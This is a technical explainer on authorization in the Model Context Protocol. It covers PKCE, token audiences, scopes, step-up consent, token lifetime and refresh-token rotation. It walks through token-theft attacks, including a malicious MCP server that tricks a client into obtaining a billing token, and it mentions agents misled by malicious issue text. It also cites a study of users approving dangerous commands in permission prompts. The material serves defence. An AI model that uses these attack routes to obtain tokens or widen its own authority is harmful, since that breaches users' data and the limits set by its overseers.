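This flow is most vulnerable when the browser returns the code to the editor. A malicious program on the developer's computer could get the code `c7Rk2mQ8` by listening on the port that the editor meant to use, or by finding the full address in a log. The editor's client ID is public, and a desktop program has no reliable secret to prove its identity. Without PKCE, the malicious program could send the code and the client ID to the authorization server and receive the developer's token.

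With PKCE, the client first generates a secret called the verifier. The values in the sample requests come from RFC 7636, the standard that defines PKCE. There the client takes 32 random bytes and writes them as 43 characters of text:

`dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk`

It then runs this text through SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 32-byte value called a hash, and encodes the result in the same way:

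`challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(verifier))`

`E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM`

The client keeps the verifier and sends only the challenge with the authorization request. The authorization server stores the challenge with the code it issues. When someone later presents the code, the server hashes the verifier sent with it and compares the result with the stored challenge. The editor passes this check, but a thief who has only the code has no verifier to send, so the server refuses to issue a token.

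A thief who also saw the authorization request would have the challenge, but there is no known practical way to recover the random verifier from its SHA-256 hash. Guessing would mean searching 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, about 10⁷⁷. PKCE also has a "plain" method in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so a thief who saw the authorization request would have everything needed to redeem the stolen code. MCP clients must therefore use the hashed method, `S256`, whenever they are technically capable of it.

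PKCE also blocks the reverse attack, in which the thief starts a login in another copy of the editor and feeds the developer's stolen code into it. That copy sends its own verifier, which does not match the challenge stored with the developer's code.

PKCE protects only the authorization code. A program that can read the editor's memory can steal the verifier too, and PKCE does not protect a bearer token once the authorization server has issued it. PKCE also does not help when a client sends its code to the wrong authorization server, because the client sends the verifier with it. The issuer check deals with that case.

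### Where the rules don't apply

Authorization remains optional in MCP, and even servers that support it over HTTP SHOULD, rather than MUST, follow the official rules. The MUSTs in the flow above therefore apply only once a developer has decided to implement it. A server that answers every request without requiring a token does not violate the protocol. The client cannot easily tell whether such a server has nothing to protect or its developer forgot to add authorization, because in both cases the server never sends the 401 response that starts the flow.

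One reason a developer might leave authorization out is the time it takes. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization. They also report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software development kits, but download counts don't show whether the resulting servers check tokens. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the revisions. A server can comply fully with the March 2025 rules and still lack protected resource metadata.

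Local stdio servers are exempt from the OAuth rules and take credentials from their environment instead, because without HTTP there is no header to carry a token and no 401 response to begin the flow. The client and server usually run under the same user account anyway.

Under this exemption, if the developer runs GitHub's server locally with a classic personal access token, no MCP rule limits how long that token lasts, which repositories it covers or where else it works. The remote version of the same server can require a token issued for that server alone, so a developer who switches to the local version to keep data on the machine may end up with a more powerful credential there. Local servers can obtain more limited credentials, for example by opening a browser and running an OAuth flow with the service behind them, but MCP's rules do not cover that flow.

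Even for remote servers, MCP leaves much of the authorization server's design to its operator. It recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't specify a lifetime. The operator also defines the scopes, so a server can follow the whole flow correctly and still issue a token whose single scope permits every tool.

### How the Agent2Agent protocol differs

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. It connects agents with other agents. For example, one company's travel-planning agent might use it to ask another company's agent to book a hotel. The receiving agent plays roughly the role of the MCP server, but it may plan and carry out a long task instead of running a single tool.

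Version 0.3 of the A2A specification, from July 2025, is less strict about credentials than MCP. Each agent publishes an agent card that describes its skills and the kinds of authentication it accepts. The options include API keys, ordinary HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and certificates on both sides of the connection. The client must send its credentials in HTTP headers with each request, and the receiving agent must check every request against its declared requirements. Production systems must use HTTPS.

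A2A leaves obtaining the credential to a process outside the protocol, whereas most of MCP's authorization rules cover that step. Unlike MCP, A2A does not require every client to use PKCE and name the server for which it wants a token. The receiving agent's developers decide what an authenticated caller may do, although the specification recommends least privilege. If a task needs another credential partway through, the agent can mark the task as `auth-required` and wait, but the client again obtains that credential outside A2A.

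A2A's flexibility about credentials suits companies that already have a contract and can agree on them in advance, whereas an MCP client often connects to a server for the first time when a user pastes in its address. However, compliance with A2A is little evidence that a credential is strong. Two companies could give their agents short-lived OAuth tokens with narrow scopes, or a shared API key that never expires, and either arrangement would satisfy version 0.3.

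## Audience: tokens that work at one server only

Companies often run several MCP servers behind one authorization server. If those servers don't check a token's audience (the service the token is for), a token for one of them may work at all of them.

### Issuer, audience and scope

Many authorization servers write access tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT is a list of statements, called claims, signed by the authorization server. The issuer claim, `iss`, identifies that server. The audience claim, `aud`, identifies the service that should accept the token, and the `scope` claim lists what the token permits there. Anyone who has the authorization server's public key can verify the signature, and changing a claim makes the signature invalid, so a thief can't replace one audience with another.

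Other tokens are random strings with no readable content. A server that receives one can query the authorization server about it, and the reply can include the audience.

Developers sometimes use scopes to indicate where a token works, but scopes usually describe only the type of access. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* gives `email` and `channels:read` as examples. If two services each define a `records:read` scope, the scope alone doesn't show which service's records the user agreed to share.

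### How the client names the server

*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707) defines the `resource` parameter, which the client used in the sample flow to name the MCP server. The authorization server should then restrict the token's audience to that server, or return the error `invalid_target` if it doesn't accept the address.

The client can send the parameter in the authorization request to set the limit of what the user approves, and again in the token request to choose from within that limit. Campbell and colleagues give the example of a client that asks for access to a user's calendar and contacts, which are separate services. The user approves both at once. The client then exchanges its code for a token that works only at the calendar service, and later uses its refresh token to get another that works only at the contacts service.

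The client could instead request one token for both services. That token would grant both scopes at both services, four combinations when the client needs only two, and either service could use it to access the other. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage clients to name a single resource per token. The refresh token still covers the whole approval, so a thief who could use it would get access to both services.

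RFC 8707 makes the `resource` parameter optional, but MCP clients MUST send it in both the authorization request and the token request, even if the authorization server doesn't support it. An MCP server MUST reject any token that doesn't name it as the audience, unless it can verify in some other way that the token was for it. A server that compares addresses character by character will treat `https://mcp.example.com` and `https://mcp.example.com/` as different, though both are valid. The Model Context Protocol recommends leaving off the final slash unless it has a meaning for that server.

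### Orders and billing

*Bind Every MCP Token to One Server* (Martyn, 2026) describes a company with a public MCP server for orders and an internal one for billing. Martyn wrote it for Zuplo, which sells an MCP gateway, but the problem doesn't depend on the product.

Suppose both servers trust the authorization server at `auth.example.com` and both use the scope `records:read`. An employee who may use either system connects an assistant to the orders server only. The access token contains these claims:

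```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "aud": "https://mcp.example.com/orders",
  "scope": "records:read",
  "exp": 1791374400
}
```

The `sub` claim identifies the employee, and `exp` is the expiry time, noon UTC on 7 October 2026. Someone copies the token from a log that morning and sends it to the billing server.

| What billing checks | What it finds | Result |
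|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid under the authorization server's key | Pass |
| Issuer | `https://auth.example.com`, which billing trusts | Pass |
| Expiry | Still in the future | Pass |
| Scope | `records:read`, which billing requires | Pass |
| Audience | The orders server's address | Fail |

In this case, the thief can read the employee's billing records even if the billing server checks the token's signature, issuer, expiry and scope. If the server also compares `aud` with its own address, it rejects the token with a 401 error. The error can include the address of the billing server's metadata, so a legitimate client that sent the wrong token can start a new flow and request the right one.

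The billing server has to check the audience itself, even if the client named the orders server correctly and the orders server checks its own tokens carefully. If a company has 20 servers and one of them ignores the audience, a thief can try a token meant for any of the other 19 at that server. WorkOS (2026), which sells login and authorization software, says developers still widely omit both the `resource` parameter and the server's audience check.

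### What a malicious server can do with a token

Giving the two scopes different names, such as `orders:read` and `billing:read`, would also have stopped the thief. This is a weaker defence against a malicious server, because the server can request any scope.

Jones, Hunt and Parecki describe this attack in *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata*, the standard clients use to find out where to get tokens. Suppose the employee connects the assistant to a free invoice-formatting tool at `https://tools.attacker.example/mcp`. The tool's metadata names the company's own authorization server, and its first error message lists `billing:read` as a required scope. MCP clients must treat the scopes in such a message as authoritative for the current operation, so the client requests `billing:read`. The employee then sees the company's real login page and may well approve. Without an audience restriction,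 the client sends the attacker a token that works at the billing server.

With resource indicators, the client must also send the authorization server the address of the server where it will use the token, which here is the attacker's. If the authorization server has a list of the company's own servers, it can reject the request with an `invalid_target` error. If it accepts any address, it issues a token whose audience is the attacker's server, and the billing server rejects that token.

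The audience restriction also limits the damage when an attacker takes over an honest server. An attacker who controls the orders server can collect the token of every user who connects to it, but any other server that checks the audience will reject those tokens. MCP separately forbids servers to forward them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that when several services accept the same token without proper validation, an attacker who compromises one can reach the others. The restriction doesn't protect the orders data itself, because the stolen tokens are valid at the orders server.

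### A server that gives another server's address

The defence in the previous example depends on the client requesting a token for the server it is really talking to. A malicious server can try to change that through its metadata, which has a field called `resource` for the server's own address:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://mcp.example.com/billing",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://auth.example.com"]
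}
```

If the attacker's server publishes this document and the client copies the address into its request, the authorization server issues a valid token for the billing server. The client then sends the token to the attacker, who uses it at the billing server. The token passes every check there, including the audience check, because the billing server is its correct audience.

Only the client can catch this trick. Jones and colleagues require it to discard the whole document if the `resource` value is not identical to the address it used. Here the client contacted `tools.attacker.example`, so the document fails the comparison. The Model Context Protocol's discovery flow includes a step to validate this metadata. A client that always fills in `resource` from the address it is about to call would be safe even without the comparison.

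When a server supplies the metadata's location in its error message, the `resource` value must exactly match the full address the client requested. This can be inconvenient for an ordinary web API, which may have hundreds of addresses under one base, because a value that gives only the base would not match. *Update to OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata Resource Identifier Validation* (McGuinness and Parecki, 2026) proposes changing the rule because it limits where the standard can be used. MCP needs a looser rule less than most APIs do, since an MCP client sends all its messages for a server to one address.

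### An authorization server that ignores the parameter

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can require clients to send the `resource` parameter, but many authorization servers are older than MCP, and some ignore parameters they don't recognise. RFC 8707 says only that the authorization server SHOULD restrict the token's audience. The MCP specification therefore claims the benefit of resource indicators only where the authorization server supports them.

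According to *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan, 2026), such a server may instead issue a token with no restriction, issue one for a default service chosen by its administrators, or accept some of the requested addresses and silently drop the rest. In each case, the client receives a normal-looking reply. OAuth clients are not supposed to read the contents of access tokens, and one that did might find an audience such as `urn:example:api`, which it has no way to match to a web address.

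This makes the attack with the invoice tool possible again. The tool's metadata gives its own address truthfully, so it passes the client's comparison, and it names a genuine authorization server. If that server ignores `resource`, it issues a token for its default audience, and the client hands the token to the attacker. The attacker can then use it at any server that accepts the default audience and the scopes the employee approved. In *Phishing/Audience Mix-Up Mitigation for Resources*, McGuinness gives the example of a malicious server that names Google's authorization server, and says MCP is vulnerable to this attack.

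A billing server that required its own address in `aud` would reject the attacker's token, but it would also reject every legitimate token from the same authorization server, since they all carry the default audience. Its operator would have to configure a separate audience for billing, if the product allows that, or replace the authorization server. Accepting the default audience would be easier but would remove the protection. An operator can check whether its authorization server has this problem by requesting tokens for two of its servers and comparing their audiences.

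McGuinness suggested that OAuth 2.1 should require an authorization server without support for resource indicators to return `invalid_target` whenever a client sends one. That would be a small change for vendors, and clients would no longer assume that a server had applied an indicator it had ignored. A later draft by McGuinness and colleagues would have the authorization server state in its reply where the token is valid, so that the client could discard a token for the wrong place before sending it. The draft is an individual proposal that the IETF has not endorsed. The March edition, *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026), also had clients discard a token if they had asked for a particular resource and the reply named none. This is the safe choice, but a client that followed it today would refuse tokens from authorization servers that restrict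 the audience properly without reporting it.

McGuinness and Hanson also concede that this confirmation doesn't prevent a malicious server from reusing a token, because several servers may accept the same broad audience and the client can't learn from the reply how each one checks it. They recommend binding the token to a cryptographic key that only the client holds.

### Many servers or tools behind one address

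A token's audience can't distinguish between servers that share an address. Suppose the company puts a gateway at `https://mcp.example.com/mcp` and runs the orders and billing servers behind it. Clients have only the gateway's address, so they request a token for the gateway. That token passes the gateway's audience check whether the call is for orders or billing. Only scopes or the gateway's own rules can limit the token to one of the two servers.

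The gateway's operator can avoid this by giving each server its own address. According to Martyn, Zuplo's gateway publishes separate metadata for `/mcp/orders` and `/mcp/billing`, so the gateway rejects an orders token at the billing address. However, a client then needs a token for each server, and the user may have to approve more than one request. Separate audiences limit what a thief can do with one token, but Zuplo's gateway is also the authorization server for these addresses, so someone who took it over could issue tokens for every server behind it.

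Servers with different addresses can still share an audience, because RFC 8707 allows an authorization server to replace the requested address with a more general one. This matters most when one hosting company runs MCP servers for several customers. If `https://host.example/customer-a` and `https://host.example/customer-b` both accept the audience `https://host.example`, a malicious customer A can take the tokens it receives and use them at customer B's server. RFC 8707 advises clients to include the part of the address that identifies the customer, but this only helps if the authorization server preserves that part and customer B's server checks it.

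An audience can limit a token to one server but not to one tool on that server, because an MCP client calls every tool on a server at the same address and puts the tool's name elsewhere in the request. It cannot, for example, limit a token to the tool that looks up an order and exclude the one that refunds it. The company could split the orders server in two, with read-only tools at one address and tools that make changes at another. That is practical for two or three groups of tools, but 40 tools at 40 addresses would need 40 tokens.

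In the GitHub example, all 2,000 pairs of tools and repositories are behind one server. If the token's audience were restricted to that server, a misled agent could still use every pair. But the restriction would stop a thief from using the token directly with GitHub's API, as long as the API checked the audience.

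## Scope: permissions for single tools and operations

A token's audience restricts it to one server, and its scopes limit what an agent can do there. For example, a server for a repository's issues might have separate `issues:read` and `issues:write` scopes.

### Requesting, granting and checking a scope

A client that contacts a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for the first time doesn't know which scopes exist, so the protocol specifies how to choose them. If the server's first 401 response includes a `scope` value, the client should request those scopes. Otherwise it should request every scope in the `scopes_supported` list of the server's metadata. If the server publishes no list, the client omits the `scope` parameter, and the authorization server has to apply a default or refuse the request.

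The authorization server shows the user the requested scopes and may grant only some of them. In a JWT, it usually writes the granted scopes as a space-separated string, such as `issues:read issues:write`. The MCP server compares this string with the scopes each operation needs. It must also accept a broader scope that includes the required one, so a token with an `admin` scope that covers reading must work for a read operation.

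A scope limits what the client may do in the user's name, but it doesn't give the user new rights. If the user isn't allowed to close issues in a repository, a token with `issues:write` shouldn't let the agent close them either. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, a common mistake is to trust the token's scopes without further checks on the server.

### A write attempt with a read-only token

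Suppose the developer's editor still has the `issues:read` token from the earlier flow. The developer reads the summary and asks the assistant to close a duplicate issue. The model calls a tool named `close_issue`, and the client sends the call with its token. The server refuses before running the tool:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="issues:write",
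  resource_metadata="https://mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  error_description="Closing an issue requires write permission"
```

The client can't get the missing scope with its refresh token, which only renews permissions the user has already approved. It therefore opens the browser again. The new authorization request has the same form as the first, with a fresh PKCE challenge, but asks for both scopes:

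```text
  &scope=issues%3Aread%20issues%3Awrite
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com%2Fmcp
```

If the developer approves, the client exchanges the new code for a new token and repeats the original call. Only the token in the headers has changed:

```http
Authorization: Bearer <new access token>
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: close_issue
```

This is step-up authorization, in which the client requests another scope when an operation needs it. The client should retry only a few times and keep track of failed attempts, so that it doesn't keep reopening the page after the developer refuses. A client that acts on its own behalf, such as a nightly job, may give up immediately because no one is there to approve the request. The Model Context Protocol also recommends that servers name all the scopes an operation needs in one response. If closing an issue also required `comments:write`, a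 server that named one missing scope at a time would send the developer to the browser twice for a single action.

Step-up authorization doesn't verify who is approving the new scope. WorkOS points out that MCP's authorization rules don't include RFC 9470, a separate OAuth standard that lets a server require a more recent or stronger login. If the developer leaves a laptop unlocked while logged in at the authorization server, a passer-by may be able to approve the scope with one click.

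### Does MCP lack authentication per tool?

Authentication establishes who is making a request. In MCP, the user logs in for the server as a whole, and the client sends the same token whichever tool it calls. The claim that MCP has no per-tool authentication is therefore true only in the narrow sense that individual tools don't have their own logins.

But the server can still require a different scope for each tool, as it did for `close_issue`. The required scope can also depend on the arguments. For example, a server could accept `issues:write` for closing an issue in a test repository but require an additional scope to close one in `web-shop`. So MCP does support per-tool authorization, which is what people who make this complaint usually want.

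*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for agents, rates OAuth 2.0 as only partly adequate. One reason is that OAuth 2.0 has no mapping between scopes and what an agent can do. Each server's developers have to write that mapping themselves.

Many MCP servers may not offer narrow scopes. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (gurudatta-stripe, 2026), a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, complained that a user who needed another scope had to log out completely and start again. The person who replied had trouble finding any MCP server with such scopes, because all the ones they used granted the same permissions as the user's account. This is one person's experience, but it suggests why progress might be slow. Developers of code editors have little reason to support step-up authorization if few servers require it, and server developers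 can't rely on it until editors support it.

### Deriving a tool's scopes from the data it reads

WunderGraph, which sells API management software, describes a working design in Soormally's *Per-Tool OAuth Scopes for MCP, Derived from Your Schema*. Its MCP server offers tools built on GraphQL, a query language in which each request lists the data fields to return. According to Soormally, every agent that connected to the first version could use every tool, whether it was a read-only analytics assistant or an administrator's agent.

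WunderGraph's customers could already mark fields in their data schema with the scopes needed to read them. In an example from the company's *Scope Enforcement*, a field called `topSecretFacts` requires either `read:fact` or `read:all`. Another field, `employee`, requires either `read:all` or both `read:employee` and `read:private`. When the MCP server starts, it looks up which fields each tool's query uses and combines their requirements. Any of four sets of scopes is therefore enough for a tool that reads both fields.

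If a token satisfies none of them, the server's 403 response names the set with the fewest missing scopes, or the first such set if there is a tie. The counts depend on what the token already contains:

| Sufficient set | Missing if the token has `read:employee` and `read:private` | Missing if the token has none of these scopes |
|---|---|---|
| `read:fact`, `read:employee`, `read:private` | 1 | 3 |
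| `read:fact`, `read:all` | 2 | 2 |
| `read:all`, `read:employee`, `read:private` | 1 | 3 |
| `read:all` | 1 | 1 |

The rule gives a sensible result in Soormally's example, where the token has the two employee scopes, so the server picks the first row and the client needs only `read:fact` in addition. But a token with none of these scopes lacks only one scope from the last row, so the same rule makes the server ask for `read:all`, the broadest permission in the table. The number of missing scopes is a poor measure of how much authority a client gains, so an operator who uses this design should be wary of listing a catch-all scope as an alternative.

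The server also checks broader scopes, such as `mcp:connect` for any request and `mcp:tools:execute` for any tool call. If the operator lets the model write its own queries, the server can't work out the scopes in advance, so it examines each query when it arrives.

The main advantage of this design is that one set of rules covers both people and agents. If a developer changes a tool's query to also read a restricted salary field, the tool's required scopes change the next time the server loads its configuration. A separate list of tools and scopes could easily fall out of date. However, someone must have marked the sensitive fields in the schema, and a server without such a schema still needs a handwritten list.

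This is a vendor's description of its own product, and parts of it are optimistic. Soormally writes that an agent can obtain missing scopes without human involvement. For a client that acts for a user, this works only if the user or an administrator has already approved the scope; otherwise the authorization server has to prompt for approval. WunderGraph also warned in its documentation that, as of April 2026, most MCP clients, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, didn't support step-up authorization after a 403 response. One workaround it suggested is to require every scope when the client first connects. The tools then work, but the client holds the broad token that the design was supposed to avoid.

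### Why authority tends to grow

Two of the July 2026 rules can leave a client with more authority than its current task needs, although the same rules call for clients to follow least privilege.

Under the scope selection order, a client that gets no hint in the first 401 response requests everything in `scopes_supported`. If the server lists 12 scopes, the client asks for all 12, even if the user only wants to read one issue. The Model Context Protocol's reason is that its clients are general-purpose programs and usually don't know enough about a service to choose among its scopes. Requesting all of them leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user, and avoids repeated interruptions.

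An editor can't be expected to know whether a bookkeeping task needs `ledger:reconcile`, but the user may not know either, and can narrow the request only if the authorization server's consent page allows it. Under the rules, `scopes_supported` is meant to contain only the minimum needed for basic use, so a server that follows them closely causes little harm. But the security guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. It describes an attacker who steals a token with `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*` because the server listed every scope and the client requested them all. The server's developer can prevent such broad requests by putting a `scope` value in the 401 response, which the rules recommend but don't require.

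The other rule concerns step-up authorization. The client should request the union of its earlier scopes and the ones the server has just named. If S₀ is the set of scopes it first requested and C₁, C₂ and so on are the sets named in later 403 responses, then after n step-ups it requests

`Sₙ = S₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ`

This set of permissions can grow but never shrink. Suppose the developer asks for a summary of issues in the morning, then has the assistant close a few of them, fix a build and publish a release. By the afternoon, the token may permit writing code and publishing releases. If the developer then asks for another summary, a malicious issue can mislead an assistant that has far more authority than it had that morning.

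The rule prevents a fault that WunderGraph ran into. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes connecting a client built with MCP's official TypeScript software to a server that required `employees:read` for one tool and `employees:write` for another. When the server asked for the write scope, the client requested only that scope and lost the read scope. The next read failed, so the client requested the read scope and lost the write scope. This loop continued endlessly, repeatedly opening the browser.

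MCP's earlier text expected servers to repeat the client's existing scopes in a 403 response. Soormally objected that a server would then have to track what each client already had, and that OAuth defines the response's scope value as what the requested resource needs. He proposed that the server name only the scopes for the operation and the client add them to its own. The July 2026 revision adopted this approach in a change that Descope identifies as SEP-2350. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents the change as support for agents with long-running tasks that need further permissions along the way.

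These are good reasons for a client to keep a scope during a task, but they don't justify keeping it afterward. The step-up flow has no step for giving a scope back. Because the union rule is only a SHOULD, an editor could start each new task with a small set of scopes, though users would then see more consent pages.

The rule is also ambiguous about refused scopes. In the step-up flow, the client starts from the scopes it previously *requested*, but another passage on the same page of the Model Context Protocol specification refers to those previously *granted*. If an editor requested `issues:read` and `admin` and the developer allowed only reading, following the flow literally would make the editor request `admin` again at the next step-up. Starting from the granted scopes would avoid this, and OAuth already requires the authorization server to inform the client when the granted scopes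 differ from those requested.

Servers can also speed up this growth. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends including related scopes that commonly work together, to reduce the number of step-ups, but warns against bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts. The server's developer has to decide which scopes are related.

### Which file, and how much money

Even a narrow scope usually names only a type of operation. A scope called `files:write` doesn't specify which files, and `payments:create` doesn't specify an amount or a recipient. A developer could put such details into the name, as in `issues:read:web-shop`, but the number of scopes grows quickly. The GitHub example would need 2,000 scopes to cover every pair of tool and repository, and the number of possible payment amounts has no practical limit.

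Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), define a parameter called `authorization_details` for this purpose. The client describes what it wants as structured data. A request to make one payment, modelled on their example, might look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "locations": ["https://bank.example/transfers"],
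    "creditorName": "Example Books",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE89370400440532013000" },
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "80.00" }
  }
]
```

The authorization server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise. It asks the user to approve this payment, then either attaches the approved details to the token or provides them when the payment service checks the token. The payment service compares these details with the transfer the client tries to make. If a misled agent tries to use this token to send €5,000 to another account, the service should refuse. The example doesn't specify how many payments are allowed, so the service also has to decide whether the client may make the same transfer twice.

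The format can also describe file permissions, as in Lodderstedt and colleagues' example of a client that may read `/myfiles/A` and both read and write `/myfiles/A/X`. Every action in an object applies to every type of data in that object, so an object that lists `read` and `write` along with `contacts` and `photos` grants all four combinations. A client that only needs to read contacts and write photos should send two objects.

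The user can also fill in details that the client doesn't know. A budgeting assistant might ask to read account balances without naming an account, and the user could pick one on the consent page. The authorization server then adds the chosen account to the details attached to the token.

MCP's list of standards doesn't include RFC 9396, and the 403 response in its step-up flow can name scopes but not an amount or a file. Combining old and new permissions would also be harder with authorization details than with scopes. A client can combine two sets of scopes by comparing names, but RFC 9396 states that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary sets of authorization details, so the authorization server needs separate logic for each type to tell whether a new request exceeds what the user has already approved.

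The client also needs to know which fields a type contains. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that clients currently depend on prior agreements for this. A bank and its partners can agree on the fields in a contract, but an editor that has just connected to an unfamiliar MCP server has no such agreement. Zehavi proposes that clients discover a type's description automatically and receive an error that explains what was missing. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, so it may change or lapse.

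In the meantime, an MCP server can enforce finer limits itself. A payment tool could require the scope `payments:create` and also refuse any transfer above €200 or to an account the user hasn't approved. These limits are stored in the server's code or settings rather than in the token, so they protect the user only if the server applies them correctly.

### Narrow scopes and the number of prompts

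Finer scopes can mean more consent pages. If a server has one scope for reading and another for writing, a client that starts with the read scope needs at most one step-up authorization. If each of 40 tools has its own scope, a client that starts with one scope may need 39. The Internet-Draft *draft jia oauth scope aggregation 01* describes how an agent on a multi-step task can be refused, and start a new authorization, each time its token lacks a required scope.

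Those pages protect users only if users read them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for one coding agent's permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post introducing a mode in which a software classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The post gives the figure in one sentence, without the number of users or prompts, the period or the method.

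The 93% figure covers prompts to run commands and modify files, not requests for OAuth scopes. A command prompt may appear dozens of times a day and typically covers one action, whereas a scope request opens a page in the browser, and approving it grants permission for as long as the client can renew its token. People might read scope requests more carefully because they are rarer, but the figure doesn't measure this.

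A high approval rate also doesn't prove that users are careless. If an agent shows 1,000 prompts and 10 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%, a higher rate than Anthropic's users had. Judging how well people review prompts requires knowing how many dangerous ones they approved.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether users refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

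This is much stronger evidence than the 93% figure, but it has limits. Anthropic published it to justify making the classifier the default, and reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a bad approval couldn't damage anything of their own. Testers who had already seen 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue doesn't explain the whole decline. Still, even if people were three times as careful with their own code, they would miss more than half of such commands.

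The same post reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Users may reject a plan simply because they would solve the problem differently, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution. But the contrast suggests that people engage more with a question about the whole task than with one about a single command.

A few scopes suit most servers, with boundaries where refusing access would matter, such as between reading and writing or between drafting a payment and sending it. A separate scope for each of 40 tools would reduce what someone could do with a stolen token, but it could also train users to approve every request. For the most dangerous operations, an administrator can configure the authorization server to refuse the scope even if the user approves it.

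OAuth also lets a client use narrower tokens without prompting the user again. As Lodderstedt and colleagues note, a client that refreshes its token can ask for fewer permissions than the user approved, and the original approval stays in place. After the developer has allowed both reading and writing, the editor could fetch a token with only `issues:read` for the next summary. Someone who copied that token from a log could read the issues but not close them. The narrower token would protect less against a misled agent, because the agent's client would probably fetch the broader token as soon as the model called a tool that needed it.

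## Lifetime and possession: limiting the use of a stolen token

Even a token that works at only one server and can only read issues is useful to a thief. The Model Context Protocol's security rules warn that tokens can be stolen from a client's storage or from a server's cache or logs. An authorization server can limit the damage by making the token expire soon or by tying it to a cryptographic key that the thief doesn't have.

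### How long a stolen token keeps working

A thief who copies a token at a random point in its lifetime can use it, on average, for half that lifetime. That is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token, so the shorter lifetime cuts the thief's time by a factor of 2,160.

Even in thirty minutes, a script that sends five requests a second can make 9,000 calls. If each call returns 100 records, the script can copy 900,000 records.

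| Credential | Lifetime | Average time left | Calls at five a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static key | 90 days | 45 days | 19,440,000 |
| Token for one session, here a working day | 8 hours | 4 hours | 72,000 |
| Ordinary access token | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 9,000 |
| Token for one call | 30 seconds, single use | 15 seconds | 1 at most |

Reducing the lifetime further has limited benefit. A stolen five-minute token has 2.5 minutes left on average, which is enough for 750 calls, and the client has to renew it 96 times in an eight-hour day, compared with eight times for a one-hour token.

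Short lifetimes work best when the thief finds the token late, for example in an old log. Suppose a token with lifetime L leaks at a random moment and the thief finds it after a delay d. If d is shorter than L, the thief's average usable time is

`(L − d)² / 2L`

After a 20-minute delay, a thief can use a one-hour token for about 13 minutes instead of 30. After a one-day delay, the token has expired, while a 90-day key can still be used for 44 days. But an attacker who can keep reading the client's memory can copy each new token as it arrives, however short its lifetime.

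A token for one call can specify the operation and its arguments, such as closing issue 212 in `web-shop`. A thief who uses it before the client does can only close that issue. However, an agent making 200 calls needs 200 tokens, which adds 20 seconds if each takes a tenth of a second to get. The client also needs a longer-lived credential to request them, and a thief would look for that instead.

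Surapani and colleagues argue for making an authorization decision on every call instead of granting a broad credential at the start. The client can keep the same token while the server checks each call against its current rules.

### Refresh tokens and rotation

A one-hour limit on access tokens achieves little if the thief also has the refresh token, because the thief can then get a new access token every hour. If the refresh token lasts 90 days, a theft at a random moment gives the thief 45 days of access on average.

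Agents depend on refresh tokens more than most programs do. Tabata notes that an agent may keep working across several systems long after the user's initial interaction, when nobody is there to log in again. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows a client to request a refresh token by adding the scope `offline_access` if the authorization server lists it. MCP servers should not request that scope, because they don't need the client to have a refresh token. An editor that only summarises issues doesn't need one either.

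Rotation, in which the authorization server replaces the refresh token at each use, makes it possible to detect a copy. Suppose the developer's editor holds a refresh token R1 and a thief copies it:

1. The thief sends R1 to the authorization server and receives an access token and a new refresh token, R2. The server marks R1 as used.
2. When the editor's access token expires, the editor sends R1 as well.
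3. The server sees that someone has already used R1, so two parties must have had it.
4. The server cannot tell which of them is the thief, so it cancels R2 and any other refresh token from the same approval. The developer has to log in again.

If the editor uses R1 before the thief does, the thief's attempt triggers the same response. The server can detect the theft only after both have used the token. If the developer's laptop is closed from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, the thief may have 63 hours of access. If the developer has stopped using the editor, the theft may never be detected, so the server should also set a maximum age for the whole approval.

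Rotation can also raise false alarms. If the server sends R2 but the connection drops before it arrives, the editor will try R1 again, which looks like theft. The same happens if two windows of the editor share a refresh token and renew it at the same time. Some authorization servers therefore accept the old token for a few more seconds, during which a thief could use it too.

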